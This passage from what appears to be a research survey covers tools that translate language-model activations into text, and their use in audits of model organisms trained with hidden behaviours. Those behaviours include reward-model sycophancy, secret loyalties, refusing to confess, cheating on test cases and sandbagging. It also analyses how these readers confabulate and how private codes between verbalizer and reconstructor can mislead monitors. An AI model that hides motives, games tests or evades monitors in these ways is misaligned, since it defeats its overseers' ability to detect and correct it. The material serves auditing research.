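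The result also depended heavily on the layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on the same organism had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual quirks but not the motivation behind them. The researchers used that same depth for all three Claude models in their general tests of NLAs, so an auditor without the earlier research could easily have chosen it and missed the answer.

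The winning descriptions may not have reflected what the model was representing at that moment. The verbalizer began as a copy of the organism, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study, and it sometimes named the study in response to generic prompts. An auditor looking for hidden knowledge can use it whether it comes from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights, but someone trying to explain why the model put chocolate in a particular recipe needs to know the source.

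### AuditBench

A single organism can't show whether a tool is useful in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, the stronger of which also penalises replies that confess.

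The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the audited model and usually had one other tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and won if any of them was right. It won 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use activations. With that tool, another model wrote many varied openings of plain text, and the audited model completed them outside the chat format.

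The effect of tools that use the model's internals depended on how the organism was made. These tools were activation oracles, the logit lens, SAEs and two kinds of steering. The table shows their average effect compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
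| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

Oracles were among the better tools in this group and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On one set of models that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle, 8 with an SAE and 1 with chat alone. The logit lens helped little on any type of model. No tool based on internals helped with models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else.

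A tool can make an audit worse by distracting the auditor. Some auditors spent their time on false leads, and others received relevant evidence but didn't turn it into the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model cheats by writing code to fit specific test cases. An SAE showed features about the input format of programming problems, and the auditors responded with generic questions about coding.

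AuditBench probably understates what oracles can do. The auditor couldn't ask the oracle its own questions or choose which activations the oracle read, and received only a fixed set of answers about activations from 50 generic prompts. Many of the behaviours appear only in particular contexts, so those activations may have contained little trace of them. AuditBench didn't include an NLA, and its auditor was a smaller model than the one in the reward-model-sycophancy audit. Its results therefore don't show that NLAs are worse than prompting, but any new reader should have to beat a well-designed prompting tool.

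### The model organism lottery

Some organisms in AuditBench may be easier to audit because they show their behaviour more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small organisms with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often.

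The results still varied widely. The tests covered activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, mostly applied to the difference between an organism's activations and those of the model it came from. The oracle's prompts were unrelated to the quirk. The training methods that produced the easiest organisms for one quirk were often not the easiest for another, and changing the base model or the source of the training data could also change the results. Reordering the training data made little difference, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the pattern.

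Most model organisms get their quirk through extra training after the model is finished, as did the secret-keeping models used to test oracles. Szablewski and colleagues also made organisms by adding the quirk to the preference data from the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident. Worryingly, these organisms were usually among the hardest to interpret with oracles or steering.

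Distillation, in which a fresh model of a different type learned the quirk from an existing organism's replies, had an even larger effect. With an oracle, an investigator identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in distilled models and 41.1% of the time in organisms trained directly. One possible explanation is that the data used to train organisms has an unnatural style that leaves traces readers can detect. A distilled model learns from more ordinary replies, so it may not acquire those traces.

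These models had only about a billion parameters, and their quirks were much simpler than a hidden motivation, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger models. But the models being compared behaved similarly, so weak tools alone are unlikely to explain the differences. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include model organisms made in several ways, including by distillation, and report how often each one shows its quirk.

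The reward-model-sycophancy organism came from a single training recipe, which included documents describing the behaviour. On AuditBench, organisms trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations. The NLA's win rate of 12–15% might therefore be lower on a model that acquired a similar motivation in another way. The Opus 4.6 cases avoid this problem because nobody planted the behaviour, but they are a few selected examples and don't show how often descriptions mislead investigators.

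### Current use at Anthropic

Anthropic also uses interpretability tools outside its pre-release audits. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team helps investigate incidents, such as cyberattacks by Claude on real systems, where it matters what the model was representing when it acted. It is also working on ways to monitor activations for misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitoring.

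## Does the text come from the activation or from the reader?

In the chocolate-recipe audit, the verbalizer may have named the invented Oxford study from its own memory rather than from the activation. The same doubt applies to any reader built from a language model, because it can draw on its own stored knowledge, reason, and write fluent text whether or not the activation supports it.

Suppose a target model reads "My name is Giulia and I'd like a recipe", and an activation oracle reports that the model takes the user to be Italian. The target model may have inferred this, or the oracle may have recovered the name from the activation and made the inference itself, which would be a case of text inversion. If the question was "Does the model think the user is Italian?", the oracle could guess "yes" from the wording alone. If the question was where Sophia Loren was born, the oracle could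 answer from its training data without using the activation. If it adds that Giulia lives in Bologna, it is probably making that up.

| What may have produced the answer | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Text inversion | Give a language model the text instead of the activation | It does as well as the reader |
| The reader's own knowledge | Ask the reader the same question with no activation | The answer stays the same |
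| Cues in the question | Reword the question | The answer changes |
| Free invention | Give the reader an activation from another text | The new output fits the original text about as well |

A reader can pass some of these controls and fail others. For example, if a reader works by text inversion, swapping the activation will change its answers because the recovered text changes too.

The swap is also a weak test if the two texts have little in common, since a description that gets only the topic right will pass. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore pair texts that are nearly the same, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge answers a question about the first text, such as who lent the book, using only an NLA's description. With $y$ for the correct answer, the score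 is

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid \text{description of the right text})}{p(y \mid \text{description of the similar text})}$$

If the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.6 with the right description and 0.2 with the other, the score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1 nats. A description that mentions only a loan scores zero. For three open models, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred training steps. This shows that the descriptions contain details specific to their activations.

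Judges also need a control, because they may report a match where there is none. Szablewski and colleagues estimated how often this happens by having the judge for one quirk grade oracle readings of model organisms trained on a different quirk.

### Answering from recovered text

Earlier papers had used a test of facts about named things to support Patchscopes and LatentQA. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran the text-only baseline on this test, giving an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

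| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA reader | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Same model, text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The LatentQA reader's large lead over Patchscopes is therefore evidence that the reader extracts information from activations well, but not that it learns anything about the target model beyond what the text provides.

The next experiment tested whether activations preserve enough of the text for inversion to work. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations. They then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, whose accuracy again averaged about 0.64. Inversion from a single activation averaged about 0.3 at best. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 from a single activation, but that result allowed many insertion layers per question. With one source layer and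 one insertion layer, it averaged about 0.1.

Inversion would be enough to explain the LatentQA reader's scores, but these results don't prove that the reader works that way. Bauer and colleagues saw a hint of the same thing with oracles. Early in their project, they trained a model on the oracle's tasks but gave it all the preceding text instead of activations, and it did about as well. They ran this only once and don't consider it strong evidence. They point out that an oracle that only matched such a model could still show which activation holds a piece of information, but would be no better than the model as a monitor.

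Whether text inversion is a problem depends on what the auditor already has. It can reveal a hidden system prompt, as in Pan and colleagues' persona test, but it adds little for an auditor who has the full transcript.

### Answering from the reader's own knowledge

To test whether a reader's answers come from the target model's activations or from the reader's own knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on three versions of a set of biographies of invented people. In the first, each person's attributes, such as country and favourite food, fit the stereotypes associated with their name. The second shuffles those attributes among the people, and the third uses made-up names and attributes. The LatentQA reader had not been trained on any of the biographies.

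The reader named the right country 72% of the time for the stereotyped biographies, 3% for the shuffled ones and never for the made-up ones. When it read activations from a model trained on the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. So its high score on the stereotyped biographies came mostly from guessing the country from the person's name.

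They then trained the reader on an expanded set of made-up biographies. Its accuracy over six attributes averaged about 24% when the target had also been trained on the biographies and about 27% when the target had not. In the second case, a reader that reported only information from the target should have scored zero. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a reader that had learned those values could get some answers right by chance. Even so, the reader's accuracy evidently did not depend on whether the target had learned the biographies.

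Oracles with broader training do better than this. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles sometimes named the secret word of Taboo models, although the word did not appear in the prompt or in the oracles' training on those models. Neither text inversion nor prior knowledge explains this well, so at least some correct answers come from the activation.

The reader's own knowledge is hardest to rule out as the source of the text when reader and target share most of their training. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes such a case with Qwen3, a Chinese model that has information about some politically sensitive events but refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The researchers asked an oracle what the model was hiding when it received prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention of Uyghurs. The oracle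 always distinguished these prompts from harmless ones. But an ordinary copy of Qwen that received only the transcript did about as well on most prompts, and sometimes better.

The oracle sometimes disclosed more about Falun Gong and Tiananmen without any activations than with them. It is itself a fine-tuned Qwen, and its training to answer questions seems to have weakened the censorship. The information that appeared to come from the target was therefore largely the oracle's own knowledge.

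### Tasks that nearby text cannot solve

Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting the tokens around an activation, which trains it in text inversion. The same researchers designed three tasks on which text inversion can't help, and the oracles were at or near chance on all of them. Two of these were the tests of arithmetic without written working and of sycophancy with no mention of the user's hint. Bauer and colleagues attribute the poor sycophancy result largely to the oracle's habit of answering "No". This can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle's AUROC on the original test was only 0.60, and a constant preference for "No" doesn't lower AUROC.

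The third task used pairs of puzzles, one complete and one with missing information. In one pair, the complete version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. From the model's answers to 25 such pairs, the researchers took 54 fragments that fit either version, such as "That means we only need to". Because the tokens were identical, any difference in the oracle's answers had to come from the context stored in the activations. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and it never identified what was missing.

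The target model may partly explain this result. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for their benchmark, describe it as one where the model lacks a key fact and does not detect the gap. If so, its activations may contain no sign of the gap for an oracle to find.

Oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Across roughly 2,300 such moments in chains of thought about arithmetic, about 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could explain from the preceding text, which left about 5%.

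They then took cases that the oracle had explained correctly and planted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning, keeping the tokens that the oracle read (such as ". Wait,") the same. In one example, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original text used the identity $(a-b)(a+b) = a^2 - b^2$, and the edited text checked the last digit. The oracle's explanation correctly switched from identities to digits, but the words "units digit" came immediately before the tokens it read. Across 15 edited examples, every correct update restated a keyword that came immediately before those tokens.

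A keyword that close may also be the concept the model was processing, so the test doesn't rule out that the oracle read something deeper than the text. But it gives no evidence that the oracle did. The paper recommends that future evaluations always include a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion.

### How the question affects the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their question-answering readers' scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. In a test about sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives a worse answer than it could, one wording was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" Another was "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which already contains a hypothesis for the reader to accept. An NLA receives no question, so it has no such cue. They found the oracles' inventions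 harder to spot than an NLA's because an oracle can build on the question. In one case, the text was about bypassing electronic locks, but the reader attributed the answer to how memorable a brand name was.

A badly worded question can also make a reader miss something obvious. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) looked for signs that a model settles on its answer before it starts to reason. As a positive control, it included activations from after the model had written its recommendation, where an oracle should succeed easily. The oracle was correct in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. Chance could account for some of that difference, and 7 was still below the pass mark of roughly 10 that the researchers had set in advance. Still, before concluding that an activation doesn't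 contain something, researchers should check that the same wording works where the answer is known to be there.

Oracles would be more useful if they could indicate when they are guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests five ways to measure an oracle's confidence on the Taboo task. The four oracles tested were right 17% to 65% of the time. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", an oracle gave 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer.

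Sampling twenty answers and counting how many agree worked much better. In the same example, agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. If the auditor can list the possible words, comparing the probabilities the oracle assigns to each works better still. This more than doubled accuracy for one oracle, apparently because generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right answer when the oracle writes freely.

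Neither method can show whether an answer came from the activation or from the reader, though. An oracle that makes the same guess for every activation will give consistent answers, and a list of candidates is itself a strong cue. This matters less on Taboo, because each model has a different word and a fixed guess would usually be wrong. A confident answer to a question like "Is the model hiding something?" would still need to be compared with a run without the activation.

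### What NLAs make up

To study how NLAs invent details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims about the text from the NLA's descriptions, then judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims usually had some connection to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

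An example from Lek and colleagues shows the same pattern. The source text stated that "Jonn Hart" is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text was giving someone's real name, but it contained three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Such errors are very common. Lek and colleagues had a judge compare each claim made by the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released with the source text. To test how useful the descriptions were, they also asked a judge to pick the text's true continuation from ten options using only the description.

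| Target model | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | True continuation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can evidently be very informative as a whole even if most of its claims are unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims in the middle column could still be true, because a correct claim about something the model had inferred would count as unsupported if the text didn't state or imply it.

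It is unclear whether training makes the problem worse. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude NLAs, but when Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and judges, and either could explain the different results.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they appeared in earlier ones. Investigators can therefore use repetition as evidence for a claim, but repetition can have other causes. A verbalizer that has learned about an invented study, or that overuses a phrase, may repeat it at many positions.

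The other sign comes from the reconstructor. For a description $z$ and a claim $c$ within it, they deleted the claim and measured how much the reconstruction error grew:

$$\Delta_c = \|h - \mathrm{AR}(z \text{ without } c)\|^2 - \|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. These are noisy averages, so $\Delta_c$ is a poor guide to any single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines false claims that the reconstruction depends on.

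These patterns all concern claims about the text, which anyone who has the text can check. Investigators mostly care about claims such as "the model suspects a test", and nobody knows whether the patterns hold for those.

### What a reader can learn to leave out

A reader may also fail to report something that the activation clearly contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested oracles on Taboo models, which give hints about a secret word, built on Qwen3-8B. Oracles were worse at reading a model if their training activations came from that model. The table shows how often they named the secret word in the setting with the largest effect.

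| The oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A Taboo model with a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A Taboo model with the same word | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot was specific to one concept. An oracle trained on activations from a model that hides "leaf" had trouble reporting "leaf" but could still report "moon", even when a single model was hiding both. Linear probes could still detect the missing word inside the oracle, so the oracle received the information but left it out of its answer. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the concept because it was present throughout training but hardly ever relevant to the right answer.

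The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read. The experiments also covered only five words and one base model. Still, they give auditors a reason not to rely only on an oracle trained on the model under investigation. An oracle trained on an earlier version, from before the suspect fine-tuning, is a simple cross-check.

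### Do the remedies work?

Bauer and colleagues got their largest single improvement on AObench from the questions about Qwen's own chains of thought, which are meant to be hard to answer by recovering nearby text. These questions at first lowered a combined score for avoiding false claims, probably because more specific answers are easier to get wrong. The score then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as they added the other changes. Their score for specific answers, adjusted so that guessing earns zero, rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a clear gain from a very low base. They report that the improved oracles still make things up frequently.

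They also tried rewarding good answers directly, including answers that changed when the activations came from a different context. This improved some test results and worsened others. The main obstacle was that the language model judges couldn't reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Zhao and colleagues' AVPO separates reading the activation from answering questions. An inverter reconstructs the source text from an activation without receiving a question. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the reconstruction already contained the mistake.

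The inverter first learns to reproduce texts word for word. It then writes eight reconstructions of each training text, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely than low-scoring ones. The score combines how well the reconstruction answers a question about the gist ($G$), how well it answers one about a detail ($D$), and how well its names and numbers match the source ($A$):

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

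On short passages, AVPO beat the best other reader by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 on details. On 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, it made up the patient's name 10% of the time, compared with 87% to 99% for three readers trained to answer questions. But AVPO got the name right only 3% of the time and the others at most 9%, so its advantage was mostly that it left out what it couldn't recover.

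This training reduced accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, which is what a model scored without any information about the patient. The share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 1% to 28%. AVPO also makes text inversion the explicit goal. Its reward compares the output with the source text, so the inverter isn't rewarded for reporting a conclusion that the target model reached but the text doesn't contain.

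For NLAs, Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which instead gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation and has it remove the noise with the help of the description. Across three models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. Flow-NLA still doesn't reward truth directly, so a false statement can earn a reward if it helps remove noise.

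Bazzani and Mossing do reward truth directly. After 500 steps of ordinary training, they added 50 steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9. It checked claims about the text against the source, and predictions against four continuations sampled from a model. For a score $s$, the change in reward was

$$\beta\,\frac{s - 5}{4}$$

A score of 9 added $\beta$ to the reward, a 5 changed nothing and a 1 subtracted $\beta$. They chose $\beta$ so that this term accounted for about half of the variation in reward. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and a judge's rating of the descriptions' vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

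Applying the same kind of supervision throughout training also made false claims rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. For the announcement of a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA had wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The description from the NLA with supervision throughout was more accurate but less informative to an investigator, because it named no university and mentioned an "academic event or presentation announcement" that was "likely" in a university setting.

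Even the short version made the NLAs less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activation with a steering vector. The judge compares descriptions with the text, which doesn't contain the added concept. Training may therefore have taught the verbalizer to leave out content that doesn't fit the text, which is the content an auditor would most need an activation reader to find.

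## Does accurate reconstruction make a description true?

Ordinary NLA training rewards only a close match between the original activation and the one the reconstructor rebuilds from the description, with no check of the description against the facts. One could argue that this is enough to make descriptions true. The reconstructor never receives the original activation, so anything it gets right beyond the average activation must come from the description, and a description full of false claims should produce the wrong vector. If so, a high FVE would be evidence that an NLA's descriptions are true, even where nobody can check them against a transcript.

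### Paraphrases and translations

The argument fails if the verbalizer passes the information to the reconstructor in a hidden code, such as the choice between two synonyms. This is called steganography. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for it by reordering the bullet points in descriptions, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. These changes keep the meaning but would disrupt such a code. Each one lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

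Compressing the description into two or three sentences also lowered FVE substantially, as did making it coherent, which included removing contradictory claims. Both changes delete content, so some drop is expected. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the second result suggests that some false text helps the reconstructor.

These tests make it unlikely that Anthropic's NLAs use a code based on exact wording. They don't test whether the descriptions are true, because a false claim is still false when translated into French.

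### Editing a description to change the model

Better evidence comes from editing descriptions. For the carrot couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the difference became a steering direction:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

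Adding this direction at the line break made Claude Opus 4.6 rhyme on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared altogether, but some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A stricter test replaces the original activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The choice of layer may therefore explain the failure in Opus, but so could an imperfect reconstruction.

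The edit from "reward" to "penalty", which made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often, is more convincing because the edited text didn't contain the desired output. The researchers averaged the steering direction over five descriptions of one token, the bracket that closes the reward tag in the system prompt. The steered model still always replied with numbers. However, its original preference for even numbers was fragile and depended heavily on the size of the reward in the prompt.

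This is decent evidence that the description was right about the reward, but it comes from the steering rather than the reconstruction score, and it covers only one claim about one prompt.

### Opposite descriptions with the same score

Denamganaï proves that the reconstruction score alone can't establish that a description is true. Suppose an NLA describes two activations correctly. Someone then swaps the words "reward" and "penalty" in everything the verbalizer writes, and makes the reconstructor swap them back before reconstructing the activations. The score stays the same, even though the descriptions can now be false.

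| What the activation represents | Original description | Description after the swap | Text the reconstructor uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers earn a reward | "reward" | "penalty" | "reward" |
| Even numbers earn a penalty | "penalty" | "reward" | "penalty" |

The reconstructions are the same as before, so FVE is too. But a person who reads the new descriptions will be wrong every time.

Proposition 3.8 generalises this. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as the swap, and let $\sigma^{-1}$ undo it. Then

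$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}$$

The relabelling cancels out, so any score that depends only on the round trip from activation to activation stays the same.

Proposition 3.9 is about a monitor $M$, a person or model that uses the descriptions to tell true accounts of an activation from false ones. If $J_M$ measures how well the monitor does, then

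$$J_M(\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = J_{M \circ \sigma}(\mathrm{AV})$$

Here $M \circ \sigma$ is the monitor $M$ applying the relabelling $\sigma$ to each text before interpreting it. In the example, reading the swapped descriptions normally is equivalent to reading the original ones with "reward" and "penalty" swapped. The monitor's success therefore depends on whether the NLA uses words in the same sense as the monitor, which the reconstruction score doesn't measure. Even a perfect FVE doesn't guarantee that a monitor will learn anything true.

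The propositions show only what is possible, so FVE could still correlate with truth in the NLAs that training produces. A complete swap is unlikely because the verbalizer starts from ordinary English summaries and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from them. Editing would also expose the swap. If an investigator changed "penalty" to "reward" in a swapped description, they would expect the steered model to give more even numbers, but it would give fewer.

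But less extreme cases do occur. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA from implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but only 0.7% of its claims were judged plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto trained small NLAs on texts made from templates, so every fact in them was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstruction depends on. With a separately trained reconstructor, most of this dependence disappeared, but the reconstruction still depended on true claims. The codes were therefore specific to the pair that had trained together. These were toy models, so it is unclear how often codes form in full-sized NLAs.

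### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description can also use every word in its ordinary sense, reconstruct the activation well and still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld argue this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description that lists words the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and also says that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The listed words identify the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The claim about bad news describes what the activation does, but replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words change the reconstructed vector.

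They apply the same reasoning to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that deleting false but relevant claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. This result makes more sense if the score measures how close the wording brings the reconstructor to the activation, and true claims tend to bring it closest. If the score measured truth, all false claims should be equally useless.

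Šekrst and Geld accept that edited descriptions can change a model's behaviour, but think this is weaker evidence than it seems. When the description includes the word "penalty", the reconstructor produces a different vector, and the model responds to that vector. This shows that the activation affects the choice of number, but not whether it holds a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs. For many audits, this distinction may not matter much, as long as the description correctly predicts how the model will behave after the edit.

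It matters more for evaluation awareness. The NLA's measure changed as expected when researchers made prompts more realistic, but a state that represented only how artificial the prompt looked would have changed the same way.

They propose listing identifying and characterising claims separately and testing a sample of the characterising ones. An investigator would edit a claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is not evidence for the claim. If it does, the investigator can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. This should take fairly little extra work, because the NLA already includes the reconstructor.

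### Telling a true account from a close one

Denamganaï tested how well descriptions help a monitor reject false accounts of a conversation. The test used 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5 7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B, and took one activation from near the end of each. Qwen2.5 7B also wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, covering its topic, its theme, and what the user and the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright".

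Each monitor ranked the true account against its rivals. The score is the share of rivals that the monitor ranked lower, so guessing earns 0.5. Because the wording alone might give the answer away, Denamganaï also ran each monitor with evidence from a different conversation, which gives a floor. The gain is the share of the distance from this floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

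$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A language model judge with Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615, with a floor of 0.563. Its gain was therefore $0.052/0.437$, or about 12%.

When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, most monitors using Qwen's descriptions or activations did well, with gains of 58% to 74%. The table shows the gains for Qwen against close alternatives. In the last column, the true account was reworded so a monitor could not succeed by recognising its style. The reconstructor served as a monitor by turning each account into a vector and comparing that vector with the activation or with the reconstruction from the description.

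| Monitor | Evidence | Original wording | True account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | Transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model judge | Description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's reconstructor | Description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| The NLA's reconstructor | Activation | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Linear probe | Activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

After rewording, only the judge's gains were distinguishable from zero. The judge gained about 25% with Gemma's descriptions, roughly twice as much as with Qwen's but far less than with the transcript. It gained 19% when an activation oracle's answers replaced Gemma's descriptions, and at most 7% with the logit lens on either model. The 19% probably understates what oracles can do, because the oracle received only a generic request to describe the text.

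Private codes between a verbalizer and its reconstructor don't explain the poor results. Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, did as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own reconstructor. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor scored 12 points higher than Qwen's on the original wording but did worse than Qwen's after rewording, for reasons that remain unclear.

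Much of the loss may occur before the verbalizer writes anything. A single activation near the end of a conversation may hold few of the conversation's details, and the probe's results also suggest this. Investigators usually read descriptions at several positions, which would probably help. The results with the transcript are near-perfect partly because a judge with the same transcript had filtered the rivals.

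Still, the experiment is direct evidence against relying on FVE. Lek and colleagues report that the released NLAs reach an FVE of 0.75 to 0.80, yet their descriptions barely help distinguish true accounts of a conversation from similar false ones. These are the easy cases, because the transcript shows which account is true. Denamganaï found a similar weakness when the question was whether a hint had caused the model's answer.

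### What the score rewards

Dingeto examined single claims by replacing each specific claim in the Qwen NLA's descriptions with a false alternative. If $\tilde r$ is the reconstruction score on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the effect of a claim $c$ is

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(\text{original description}) - \tilde{r}(\text{description with } c \text{ made false})$$

The descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% had an effect above 0.05. This is a lower bound, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a description hardly changed the score, while masking its content words lowered it sharply, so the reconstruction seems to depend on the gist and hardly at all on individual facts. Many of these facts were probably not in the activation,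 since linear probes recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist. If making a claim false barely lowers the score, training will do little to correct it.

More training can therefore raise FVE without making descriptions more useful to an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing, whose NLAs became worse at dating prose and naming maths techniques as reconstruction improved, suggest three reasons why a description might omit something useful:

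- The activation may not contain it, as may be the case for a blog author's age or the influence of a hint.
- The activation may contain it, but mentioning it may not help reconstruction enough. This fits the falling scores.
- Mentioning it may help reconstruction, but the verbalizer may not have learned to do so yet. This may be true of secret words and added concepts, so their scores might improve further.

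Only in the last case would we expect more of the same training to help.

Lek and colleagues combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index and compared it with FVE during training. The correlation was 0.78 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.90 for Apertus 8B, another open model. These results show that an NLA's FVE can improve while its descriptions become less reliable. They don't show that better reconstruction leads to false claims, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other.

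### A reward for more than the average

Lek and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual reward that would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. Several activations may fit the same description $z$, but the reconstructor has to output one vector $u$. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit and all vectors have length 1, the lowest possible error is

$$\min_{\|u\|=1} \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - u\|^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

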